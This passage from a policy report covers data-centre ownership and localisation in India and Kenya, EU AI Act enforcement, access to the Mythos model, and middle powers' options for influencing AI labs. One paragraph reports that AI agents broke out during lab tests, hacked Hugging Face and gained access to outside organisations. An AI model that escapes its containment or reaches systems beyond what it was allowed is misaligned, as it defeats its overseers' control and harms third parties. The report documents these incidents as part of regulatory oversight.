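|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% or less |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects but about half of the investment, because their sites are much bigger. Their exact share of investment is uncertain because the operator is unknown for a large part of it. The share would be 48 percent if American companies ran none of the unattributed projects and 84 percent if they ran all of them. Among projects with a known operator, it is 75 percent.

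Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share at about 53 percent of investment. That figure includes Chinese companies' sites inside China, which are not foreign-operated. Without them, the share falls to about 49 percent. Their list of projects ends in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf deals, and includes projects that may never open.

The definition of an operator is also broad enough to cover Equinix, an American company that mainly rents space and power to customers who bring their own servers. Equinix can cut the power but normally can't read the data, so an American order to it would achieve less than one to AWS.

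The finding means that a data centre often answers to two governments. The host government can inspect the building, tax it or cut its electricity. The operator's home government can give the company orders, and has its executives and most of its assets within reach. If the two governments' orders conflict, the company has to break one country's law, and the outcome depends on which government can hurt it more. Richardson and colleagues suggest that governments decide in advance how much political effort they would put into such a dispute. Building with local firms instead is also risky, since 12 percent of all the projects ran into delays, cancellations or other serious trouble, usually because of local politics or a shortage of money, power, staff or chips.

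### India's rules and the labs' response

India's strictest localisation rule covers payments. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India ordered payment companies to store complete transaction data only in India. It later allowed them to process a payment abroad if they deleted the foreign copy and brought the data back within a day. In 2021 it barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from adding new Indian customers because they had not complied. It lifted Mastercard's ban after nearly a year, once it was satisfied with the company's compliance.

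India is fairly permissive about most other personal data. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets companies send data abroad except to countries that the government names. Rules issued in November 2025 also let the government list categories of data that the largest companies must keep in India. A chatbot company can't be sure which of its records might end up on that list, so it has a reason to build some storage in India before the government requires it.

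In May 2025 OpenAI began letting businesses, universities and software developers store their ChatGPT and developer data in India. The offer covered data "at rest", meaning the saved copy, and excluded the free accounts that most Indian users have. The model could still run in another country when answering a question. OpenAI plans to use 100 megawatts of capacity in Tata's data centres, which could let it run more of its models in India.

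The newest models have been slower to reach local data centres. In July, Classmethod found Fable 5 in five AWS regions, but not in Mumbai or Hyderabad, where AWS also has data centres. An Indian bank required to store and process its data in India could not have used the model through AWS then. Indian payment companies had already faced the same obstacle with Mythos, which ran only on American servers.

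India has gone further than most countries in building computing capacity that its own firms operate. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* that the government subsidises 34,381 AI chips at 14 cloud providers, so users pay 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour for each chip. They also report that the Indian company Sarvam trained two large language models on 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips for roughly $30 million. Richardson and colleagues list India among the countries with substantial data-centre investment that has no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

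In July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Neither Indian nor American law required Microsoft to do this. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. India's influence came from Microsoft's large business in the country and had little to do with where Nayara's data was located.

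### Kenya's geothermal data centre

Kenya's best-known attempt to host computing domestically began in May 2024, when Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion data centre at Olkaria, northwest of Nairobi. It would run on geothermal power, which is available day and night, and provide Microsoft's Azure cloud services to governments and businesses in East Africa.

The developers had not broken ground by September 2025, and the project missed its original opening date of May 2026. President William Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity. He said the site would need a third of Kenya's roughly 3,000 megawatts of installed capacity, and that "we would need to shut off power for half the country" to switch it on, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

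Other explanations for the stalled data centre involve money. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* reports that Microsoft wanted a guarantee that Kenyan public bodies would buy a set amount of computing capacity each year, but the government would not commit to as much as Microsoft asked for. Officials told Semafor that Kenya's Treasury had also declined to approve the project's funding.

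The delay probably has more to do with money than electricity. Early reports described a first stage of about 100 megawatts that might grow to a gigawatt. Ruto's figure matches the full gigawatt, while a 100-megawatt site would need only about three percent of installed capacity. He also had a reason to stress the shortage, because he was using the project to justify raising $38 billion for power plants and other infrastructure.

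Nobody has formally cancelled the Olkaria project. John Tanui, the top civil servant for technology, said the plans were "not failed or withdrawn" but that the scale still needed "some structuring", PC Gamer reported. In September, Microsoft put Angela Nganga, whose background is in government relations, in charge of its East Africa business. *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) described Olkaria as the company's most stalled African project.

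If the project had gone ahead, Kenya's role would have been limited. The site is in an industrial park owned by the state power company, KenGen. According to Global Voices' *From blooms to bytes* (2026), G42 was to lead on infrastructure and Microsoft was to provide the software and cloud platform. Kenya would have been the landlord and electricity supplier and, under Microsoft's proposed terms, a guaranteed customer. The CLOUD Act would have applied to whatever Kenya's ministries stored there.

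Smaller projects have moved faster. Nxtra, a subsidiary of Airtel Africa, began building a 44-megawatt site at Tatu City, near Nairobi, in September 2025 and planned to finish it this year. In June 2026 technology firms launched a service to keep sensitive data in the country, which Njaaga, in *Tech firms launch country first sovereign cloud to protect sensitive data*, calls Kenya's first sovereign cloud. allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) reports that experts draw the same lesson from Olkaria. *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (Whitehead, 2026) describes an exception to the trend towards smaller sites, a proposed data centre that would avoid the shortage of grid power by running entirely off the national grid.

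Kenya is still better supplied than most of Africa. The continent has 0.6 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026). More than half of its roughly 256 data centres are in South Africa (64), Nigeria (28), Kenya (19), Morocco (14) and Egypt (13), according to Agbeyangi and Lukose's *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). Syed and colleagues estimate that the continent has roughly 15,000 AI chips, less than half the number the US government approved for G42 alone. A strict requirement to keep AI processing at home would rule out using large models in many African countries.

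### Electricity and water for a 100-megawatt site

Computers that draw 100 megawatts all year use 876 gigawatt-hours. In an efficient new building, cooling and other equipment add about 20 percent, bringing the total to roughly 1,050 gigawatt-hours. Kenya generates about 14,000 gigawatt-hours a year, so the first stage at Olkaria could have used around seven percent of the country's electricity. A full gigawatt would have used about three quarters, and in that sense Ruto's warning was fair.

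Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water. Syed and colleagues cite a range of 1.8 to 3.0 litres for each kilowatt-hour the computers use. A 100-megawatt site would need about 1.6 billion litres a year at the low end and 2.6 billion at the high end, which is the rate behind their estimate for the hot, dry United Arab Emirates. The table applies the water rates implied by their national estimates, and their figures for each country's grid emissions, to a site of this size.

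| Country | Litres per kilowatt-hour | Water per year | Carbon dioxide per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 3.0 | 2.6 billion litres | 490,000 tonnes |
| India | 2.0 | 1.8 billion litres | 700,000 tonnes |
| Kenya | 1.2 | 1.1 billion litres | 100,000 tonnes |

These are modelled averages, and the Kenyan rate is below the range that Syed and colleagues cite, so a real site there might use 50 percent more water. The Emirati figure equals the daily use of about 14,000 residents at 500 litres each. That is modest for a country of about ten million people, but it covers only one hundred megawatts, or two percent of the planned campus.

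Syed and colleagues warn of a loop in the Gulf, where cooling needs desalinated water, desalination needs energy, and using more energy increases emissions. The loop is weak. Modern plants use about 3.5 kilowatt-hours to desalinate a cubic metre, so 2.6 billion litres would take about nine gigawatt-hours, or roughly one percent of the site's own consumption. Older plants that boil seawater use several times more.

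Water shortages are more worrying in India, where data centres may compete with farmers for river water and groundwater. The paper's figure of 150 billion litres for Indian data centres in 2024 looks too high for cooling alone. India had well under two gigawatts of data centres that year, which would evaporate less than 35 billion litres at two litres per kilowatt-hour. The larger figure probably includes water used at power stations.

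Both problems depend partly on design. Syed and colleagues calculate that submerging the computers in a cooling liquid would cut data centres' water use in the Emirates by 98 percent. A government can require this as a condition of the building permit, one of the few decisions about a foreign-run data centre that it fully controls.

### When localisation is worth the cost

Supporters of localisation argue that a privacy regulator can't protect data it can't reach. That is true for inspections, and local storage also helps police, since an Indian detective who needs messages stored in California may wait many months for a formal request to go through. But regulators largely want a company they can fine, and a law can require a local office without requiring a local server. The Reserve Bank of India had leverage over Mastercard because it could stop new business in a market the company badly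 wanted.

Speed is a weaker reason to host chatbots at home than to host most other software there. A request from Nairobi to Europe and back takes around 150 milliseconds. In Classmethod's July test, Fable took about 2.5 seconds to write a single sentence, so moving the computers closer would have cut the wait by roughly six percent. Live voice translation or card fraud checks would benefit more.

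Job creation is a weak reason to insist on local data centres. Syed and colleagues mention a $300 million American investment in African data centres that created 31 megawatts of capacity and roughly 100 direct jobs, or about $3 million per job. Construction employs many more people, but only for a year or two.

Local computing does help a country develop its own models, but this takes much less computing than the large campuses provide. Syed and colleagues estimate that training a national language model on 4,096 chips takes about 3,760 megawatt-hours, which a 100-megawatt site uses in under two days. A country that mainly wants its own models could rent a few thousand chips or share a regional centre with its neighbours instead of hosting a large campus.

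A localisation rule also raises companies' costs, which hurts small markets most. OpenAI can justify separate storage in India, but a start-up in Kampala that sells to clinics in five countries might need servers in all five, and a foreign lab might decide not to serve a small country at all. Bangladesh's draft AI policy would require health, biometric, financial and security data to stay in the country. According to Syed and colleagues, the draft doesn't address where to put the data centres, although more than a fifth of the country's land floods in an average year.

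Keeping all data and computing at home can also be dangerous. Ukraine changed its law in February 2022, days before Russia's full-scale invasion, so that ministries could move their data to foreign clouds. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf this year give other governments a reason to consider keeping a copy of their data abroad.

The most serious objection to requiring data at home is that it makes surveillance by the home government easier. Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act lets senior officials order companies to intercept or decrypt messages without a judge's approval, and the 2023 data protection law lets the government exempt its own agencies from it. The home government may be a much bigger threat to a journalist in Delhi than an American prosecutor is, and it can reach a server in Mumbai more easily than one in Oregon. Countries with independent courts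 and a regulator willing to refuse ministers face less of this risk.

A hospital or newspaper can protect stored records from both governments by encrypting them and keeping the key itself, wherever the server is. This works much less well for a chatbot, because the model needs the unencrypted text to answer.

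## The EU AI Act as a test of market power

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for how companies test and secure their most capable models, wherever they train them, as a condition of selling them in a market of about 450 million people. A data localisation law, by contrast, can decide where a lab stores its data but doesn't change the model. If a large market alone can change what frontier labs do, the effect should appear first in the EU.

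### What the Act and the Code of Practice require

The strictest duties apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk, and frontier models passed that threshold years ago. A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when it knows it is developing such a model. The company must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission's examples of systemic risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

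The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice. Under its safety chapter, a company writes a framework before release that sets out what will trigger an evaluation, who is responsible and how it will reduce each risk (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

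These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or recalled from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or three percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A lab with $40 billion in sales could therefore owe up to $1.2 billion. Detailed rules on how a lab must open its model to testers followed on 10 August.

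The EU amended the Act just before this. The amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed most rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or later. Some headlines about a delay were misleading, because the powers over model developers began on schedule. The amendment also strengthened the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the office now has sole responsibility for products such as ChatGPT, where one company makes both the model and the application.

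### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its formal powers when those fail. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests.

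The AI Office then looked more closely at OpenAI and Anthropic. During tests in the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken out and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing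 the companies' replies.

The investigations may fail because of an exemption for research. Lawyers told the press that the Act does not cover incidents during testing, but people familiar with the Commission's thinking said that such incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission's case looks stronger if the escaped agents ran on models that the company was already selling, because the exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover some of the most dangerous work that labs do.

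The AI Office is also small. It has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, and the Commission has asked for 38 more. The research group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) quotes an open letter's complaint that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations, which the EU can't yet verify.

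The Commission has so far issued no fines under the Act and ordered no changes to a model, and there is no public sign that it has used its right to test one. US pressure may be part of the reason for its caution. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

### ENISA's negotiations over Mythos

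Mythos was the first model that the EU badly wanted but could not get. In May, when Britain's testing institute already had access, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The privacy association IAPP quoted a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying that once the August powers began "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". OpenAI took the opportunity to offer its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted European defenders. Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* judged that the offer was as much about competing with Anthropic as about diplomacy.

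In late May, after EU lobbying, Anthropic proposed to admit ENISA to Project Glasswing. According to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. An ENISA source told Agence Europe that the agency's access was not yet confirmed.

Press reports said that the American order of 12 June cut ENISA off from the model, though the agency had probably not begun to use it. The order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the older Mythos Preview kept running for some of the organisations that Anthropic had admitted first. Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos, both American, confirmed that they still had it, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). ENISA had been outside the programme all spring, so it had no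 older version to fall back on.

The EU now had to negotiate with the White House, because Anthropic could no longer grant the access it had offered. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about three months after the offer, for defensive purposes only and without access to the newer version 5.1.

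The AI Act probably explains little of this. Anthropic made its offer two months before the Commission could enforce anything. The prospect of enforcement in August may have helped, but Japan's government announced access in the same week, and Japan has no law that threatens AI labs with fines this large.

The Commission's new power also doesn't match what ENISA wanted. It lets the AI Office examine a model to check compliance or investigate a danger, but it does not oblige Anthropic to let a security agency use Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Belgian hospitals' software. The Act applies to models that a company puts on the EU market, so a lab that offers its best model only to American organisations can argue that it does not yet cover that model. Threatening to close the EU market also puts little pressure on a company that is holding its product back rather than trying to sell it.

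The Commission and ENISA are now drafting a blueprint for access to advanced models and building a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. This work would address reasonable worries about letting a powerful hacking tool into EU systems, but it would not affect an American export order.

### Leicht's case for giving up on influence

The policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks this sort of effort is a mistake from the start. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that "middle powers" (roughly the G20 members other than the United States and China) cannot shape how the two leading countries develop AI. He addresses the essay to people who work on AI safety, many of whom have spent years on European regulation and international treaties.

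Leicht mainly argues that the AI Act will hold only as long as it is easy to obey. If a rule becomes a burden, Leicht expects the lab to ask the US administration for help and Europe to back down for fear of retaliation. Leicht accepts that a large market once gave Brussels influence abroad, as with the GDPR, its 2018 data protection law, but argues that this depended on mid-level officials settling the details while few politicians were watching, which is no longer the case.

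Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. It makes safety rules look like a European import in American politics, and it asks governments to use scarce bargaining power on a global cause when their voters want them to look after their own country. Leicht would rather the same people worked on defences at home. Criminals will target rich populations whose governments are slow to prepare, and a European government that can't regulate a model can still pay for protection against its misuse. Job losses are another concern, because Washington can tax the labs if AI replaces American workers, but a country where money once paid in wages goes to California has much less to redistribute.

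In the essay, Leicht is even more pessimistic about the UN's attempts to agree on limits for AI, because he sees no way that the US government would let other countries dictate what it does.

### The replies to Leicht

There is some evidence that labs change their products in response to European regulators, though the best documented case predates the AI Act. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT, partly because users had no say over whether OpenAI trained on their conversations. Within four weeks OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to opt out. The company said it had been working on this for months, so Italy may only have sped it up. There is less evidence of changes under the AI Act itself. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de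 sécurité*. The Commission says its dialogues aim to improve how labs handle systemic risks, but it has not published an example of a model that is safer as a result.

Leicht anticipates the argument that the EU's rules increase transparency, and asks how much they add to SB 53, a California law that already makes large developers publish their safety plans. The EU's rules add a foreign government that can ask follow-up questions and test the model if it dislikes the answers. That seems worth having when the US government keeps its own framework secret. The risk assessments describe the same models people use in Accra and Asunción. However, the labs send their full reports to the AI Office in confidence, and the Code asks them to publish summaries only where that helps to reduce a risk, so outsiders benefit mostly if the office acts on what it reads.

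Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly over concerns about AI and data centres, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules, according to Uuk's summary of Financial Times reporting. Leicht is probably right that even a Democratic administration would not invite Europeans to regulate American companies. But Congress could impose similar duties on the labs for its own reasons, and complying with the EU rules would then cost them very little extra. An AI Office with a few years' practice could make much better use of that opening than one that had waited for it.

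Leicht's essay ends by allowing that middle powers could affect development again once they are strong, so the dispute is largely about what to do first. Leicht's worry about scarce talent makes sense for a small movement of researchers and campaigners, but less for the EU, which can employ 72 people on safety and compliance and still pay for better hospital backups. The fear of American retaliation is the better argument, though it is untested. Leicht would look right if the Commission dropped its cases after a tariff threat. If the Commission instead ordered OpenAI to contain its agents better, and OpenAI did so in all its laboratories, Leicht's prediction would be wrong on its central point.

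### Chip-making machines and memory

Some middle powers control things that the labs can't do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on AI chips. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* describes export controls on ASML's machines as an appealing "desperation move" for countries that AI is leaving behind.

Refusing to sell more of these machines would limit the growth of chip output only a year or two later, because chip factories already own many of them. Refusing to service the installed machines would do harm sooner, but it would hurt TSMC in Taiwan before it hurt anyone in California. ASML also gets the light sources for these machines from its plant in San Diego, so Washington could stop ASML's production in return.

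A South Korean ban on exports of high-bandwidth memory would work faster, probably holding up new AI chips within months. Every advanced AI chip needs this memory, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. But a ban would also cut off one of South Korea's most valuable exports, and the third big maker, Micron, is American and would gladly take the customers.

The Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan hold the strongest positions in the chip supply chain, and all of them rely on American military protection. None is likely to risk that protection over how a lab tests its models. They could more plausibly trade cooperation on export controls for concessions. The United States has repeatedly pressed the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales to China, and the Dutch government could ask for something in return, such as written notice before any future cutoff of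 American models.

### Pooling computers, testers and orders

Brookings and Chatham House both propose that middle powers pool their capacity. Pooling computers is the most expensive way to do this. It would take about a dozen projects the size of Japan's Noetra using H100s, or perhaps five using newer chips, to build the largest cluster the old Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved Indian company. The members would have to agree on a site, a language mix and a refusal policy, and every chip would still come from Nvidia under American export law. Still, a shared model could be good enough for most public services, and no foreign lab could withdraw it.

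Pooling testers is much cheaper. The Singapore-led exercise showed that governments can divide the work by language. A standing group could do the same for each new release and publish the results. A lab could refuse the group early access, but members could still test a model on the day it went on sale.

Joint purchasing has a good precedent in medicine. Since the late 1970s the Pan American Health Organization has bought vaccines for much of Latin America through a single fund, through which Paraguay pays the same price as far larger countries. A similar fund for AI services could ask for terms that no small buyer gets alone, such as safety tests in local languages or three months' notice before a lab withdraws a model. Labs might break up the group by offering its biggest member a better deal. A lab's promise of notice would not bind the US Commerce Department, so the contract should name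 a fallback model that the buyers can run themselves.

### The proposal to coerce the frontier states

Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, have made a far more extreme proposal. According to Leicht, their paper calls for a coalition of middle powers to stop dangerous AI development and to back its demands by threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure, including that of the United States, a longstanding ally of most of these countries.

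The argument for it depends on how dangerous one thinks superintelligence is. If a lab were likely to build something that killed everyone, the citizens of France or Brazil would have as much at stake as Americans, and polite requests have rarely worked. Leicht credits the two groups with being honest about what it would take to change American AI development from outside.

But Leicht thinks the plan is politically impossible, for reasons that are hard to rebut. It offers no way to back down once a threat has failed. Any member could get a large reward from Washington or Beijing for leaving the coalition, and the first to leave would get the best one. Voters in a dozen countries with different governments would all have to accept the risk together.

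The coalition would also be partly threatening itself, because European hospitals, banks and ministries run on the same American clouds that a saboteur would want to damage. A threatened government would probably move its leading labs under military protection, where outsiders would know even less about them. Countries outside the coalition would lose their cloud services without having had a say in the dispute. Leicht adds that even being associated with such a plan could discredit ordinary safety work in the United States, which is a reason to keep the plan well apart from the case for the AI Act.

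### What this offers Ghana or Paraguay

Ghana has about 35 million people and Paraguay between six and seven million. Their combined economies are less than one percent the size of the EU's. Neither makes anything that Nvidia or OpenAI can't get elsewhere. Paraguay does have surplus hydroelectric power, but other countries' data centre deals suggest that electricity attracts investment but gives a country very little say over models.

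Both countries can gain from rules made in Brussels, mainly where the danger crosses borders. If the Commission's questions lead OpenAI to contain its agents better, a hospital in Kumasi is safer too. One reason to expect this is that, as Leicht points out, labs can't feasibly develop a wholly separate product for one market. That is true of training and of security inside the lab, but less true of filters and settings, which a company can switch on for Europeans alone, as X did country by country with Grok.

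What other countries gain also depends on European priorities. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic where their incidents had affected the EU, so a break-in at a company in Accra would be incidental to its inquiry. If European regulators push labs to test in Spanish, an official EU language, Paraguayans will benefit. No EU country has the same reason to ask for tests in Guaraní, which most Paraguayans speak, or in Twi, which is widely spoken in Ghana. Ghana has no vote on the Act and no right to see the reports that labs file under it.

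Ghana could ask for those reports without passing a law of its own. A ministry buying an AI service could require the supplier to hand over the safety documents it has already prepared for the AI Office, minus any parts that would help an attacker. This would take the company little extra work, and a refusal would be informative. Paraguay could use the same clause. If a group of small buyers adopted it together, a lab that refused would have to explain why it tells the AI Office about a model's risks but won't tell them, when it is selling them the same model.

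Leicht wrote his advice on resilience for richer countries, but parts of it suit small countries better than trying to influence the labs. Ghana's Cyber Security Authority does not need foreign approval to set deadlines for banks to install software fixes, or to make mobile-money companies rehearse a day without their main systems. These measures would help against an attack by any model, including open-weight models, which the EU cannot recall.

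## UN bodies and company consultations as channels of influence

Ghana and Paraguay have no vote in the European Union, but each has a vote in the United Nations General Assembly equal to that of the United States. Their citizens can also tell a lab how its chatbot should behave when the lab consults them. Both channels grew in 2025 and 2026. Governments set up a UN scientific panel on AI, held the first worldwide conference on AI rules and founded a new organisation in Shanghai, while OpenAI and Anthropic surveyed more than 130,000 people. Nothing the governments produced binds a lab, and the surveys have led to a couple of small changes in models.

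### The UN scientific panel

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they report on existing research into AI's opportunities and risks, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. The reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

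The United States had turned against the project by the time the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. Its representative demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. About 70 countries did not vote.

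The UN scientific panel published a preliminary report on AI governance on 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that governments need evidence to act, but it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

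A ministry in Accra that can't afford its own testing institute gets a free assessment from the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose members don't work for the labs' home governments. But the panel's mandate covers existing research, so it can't demand to examine a model before release. Like everyone else, it depends on what the labs choose to publish about unreleased models.

### What governments asked for in Geneva

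The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, after six months of consultations. Attendance counts vary. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The Dialogue's two chairs later cited 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Even by the lowest count, the Dialogue included far more countries than the G7, where governments had discussed access to American models three weeks earlier.

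Egriselda López of El Salvador, one of the chairs, said many countries had been "eager to finally have a say". Before the meeting, her co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. The meeting ended with a non-binding summary written by the chairs.

The governments' statements also show that they were far from agreeing on a charter. The EJIL: Talk! analysis by the legal scholars Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns found no mention of human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all asked for AI grounded in human rights law. Hardly any governments proposed a forum that could keep AI development from threatening peace or security.

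Countries repeatedly demanded access to the technology and the ability to govern it at home. This was a reasonable priority, since they had just watched the US government switch off two models overnight. However, the Dialogue has no models or chips to distribute, and the US government, which controls most of them, says the UN should not be discussing the subject. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

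The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 got further with the companies. It was the first to be held in a developing country in a series of government summits on AI that began in Britain in 2023. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which is voluntary. The labs also made voluntary commitments in New Delhi on language testing and on providing data about how people use AI. Those commitments are probably the closest any of these meetings came to changing a model. Few other countries could host an event that the labs' chief executives want to attend.

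### The organisation in Shanghai

Nine days after the Dialogue closed, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twelve of the signatories are Asian and ten are African, and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental body that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xinhua, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*). China was the first country to ratify the agreement, when its legislature approved it on 6 November. Three days later, the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and said the organisation was still being set up (Yicai, 2026).

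So far the members can mainly expect training. Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If the places were shared equally among the Group of 77's 134 members, each country would get seven or eight a year.

Cai and Guan argue that signing agreements and joining negotiations matter less than whether a country can evaluate models, regulate what it buys, build its own datasets and get computing power. A few trained officials would help with the first two, which might make a noticeable difference to a small government. But none of WAICO's announced aims gives members a say in what DeepSeek or Alibaba trains its models to refuse.

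Membership may also have drawbacks. Schoemaker, who directs a research programme on digital governance in Geneva, counts four competing plans for governing AI that outside countries faced in a single fortnight in July. In *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), Schoemaker argues that a government with few experts is choosing whose system to legitimise when it joins one. A country that joins WAICO gives Beijing evidence of international support, and may receive a warning letter from Washington if the State Department sends the one it has drafted.

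### Talks without the outsiders

In late 2026 the discussions most likely to affect the pace of AI development involved two governments and a few companies. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but didn't describe them. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

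The labs also made proposals. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body overseen by Washington. Schoemaker writes that the body would vet frontier models before they reached the American market. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Four days later Anthropic published its own figures on the measure OpenAI had suggested, which is how well a model predicts text. It offered to work with OpenAI but doubted that the measure was a good one.

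None of this binds anyone yet either, but unlike the participants in Geneva, these participants could carry out whatever they agreed. A slower pace would give a bank in Accra longer to install software fixes before attackers get the next model. It might also lengthen the period in which the strongest models stay inside the labs or with a few American partners. Governments in Africa and Latin America could reasonably disagree about which effect matters more, and neither channel gave them a way to be heard on it.

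### What the labs have asked the public

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec and Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution, which describe how their models should behave. Both companies train their models to follow these documents, so a person in Nairobi who got one sentence changed could affect the answers users get everywhere.

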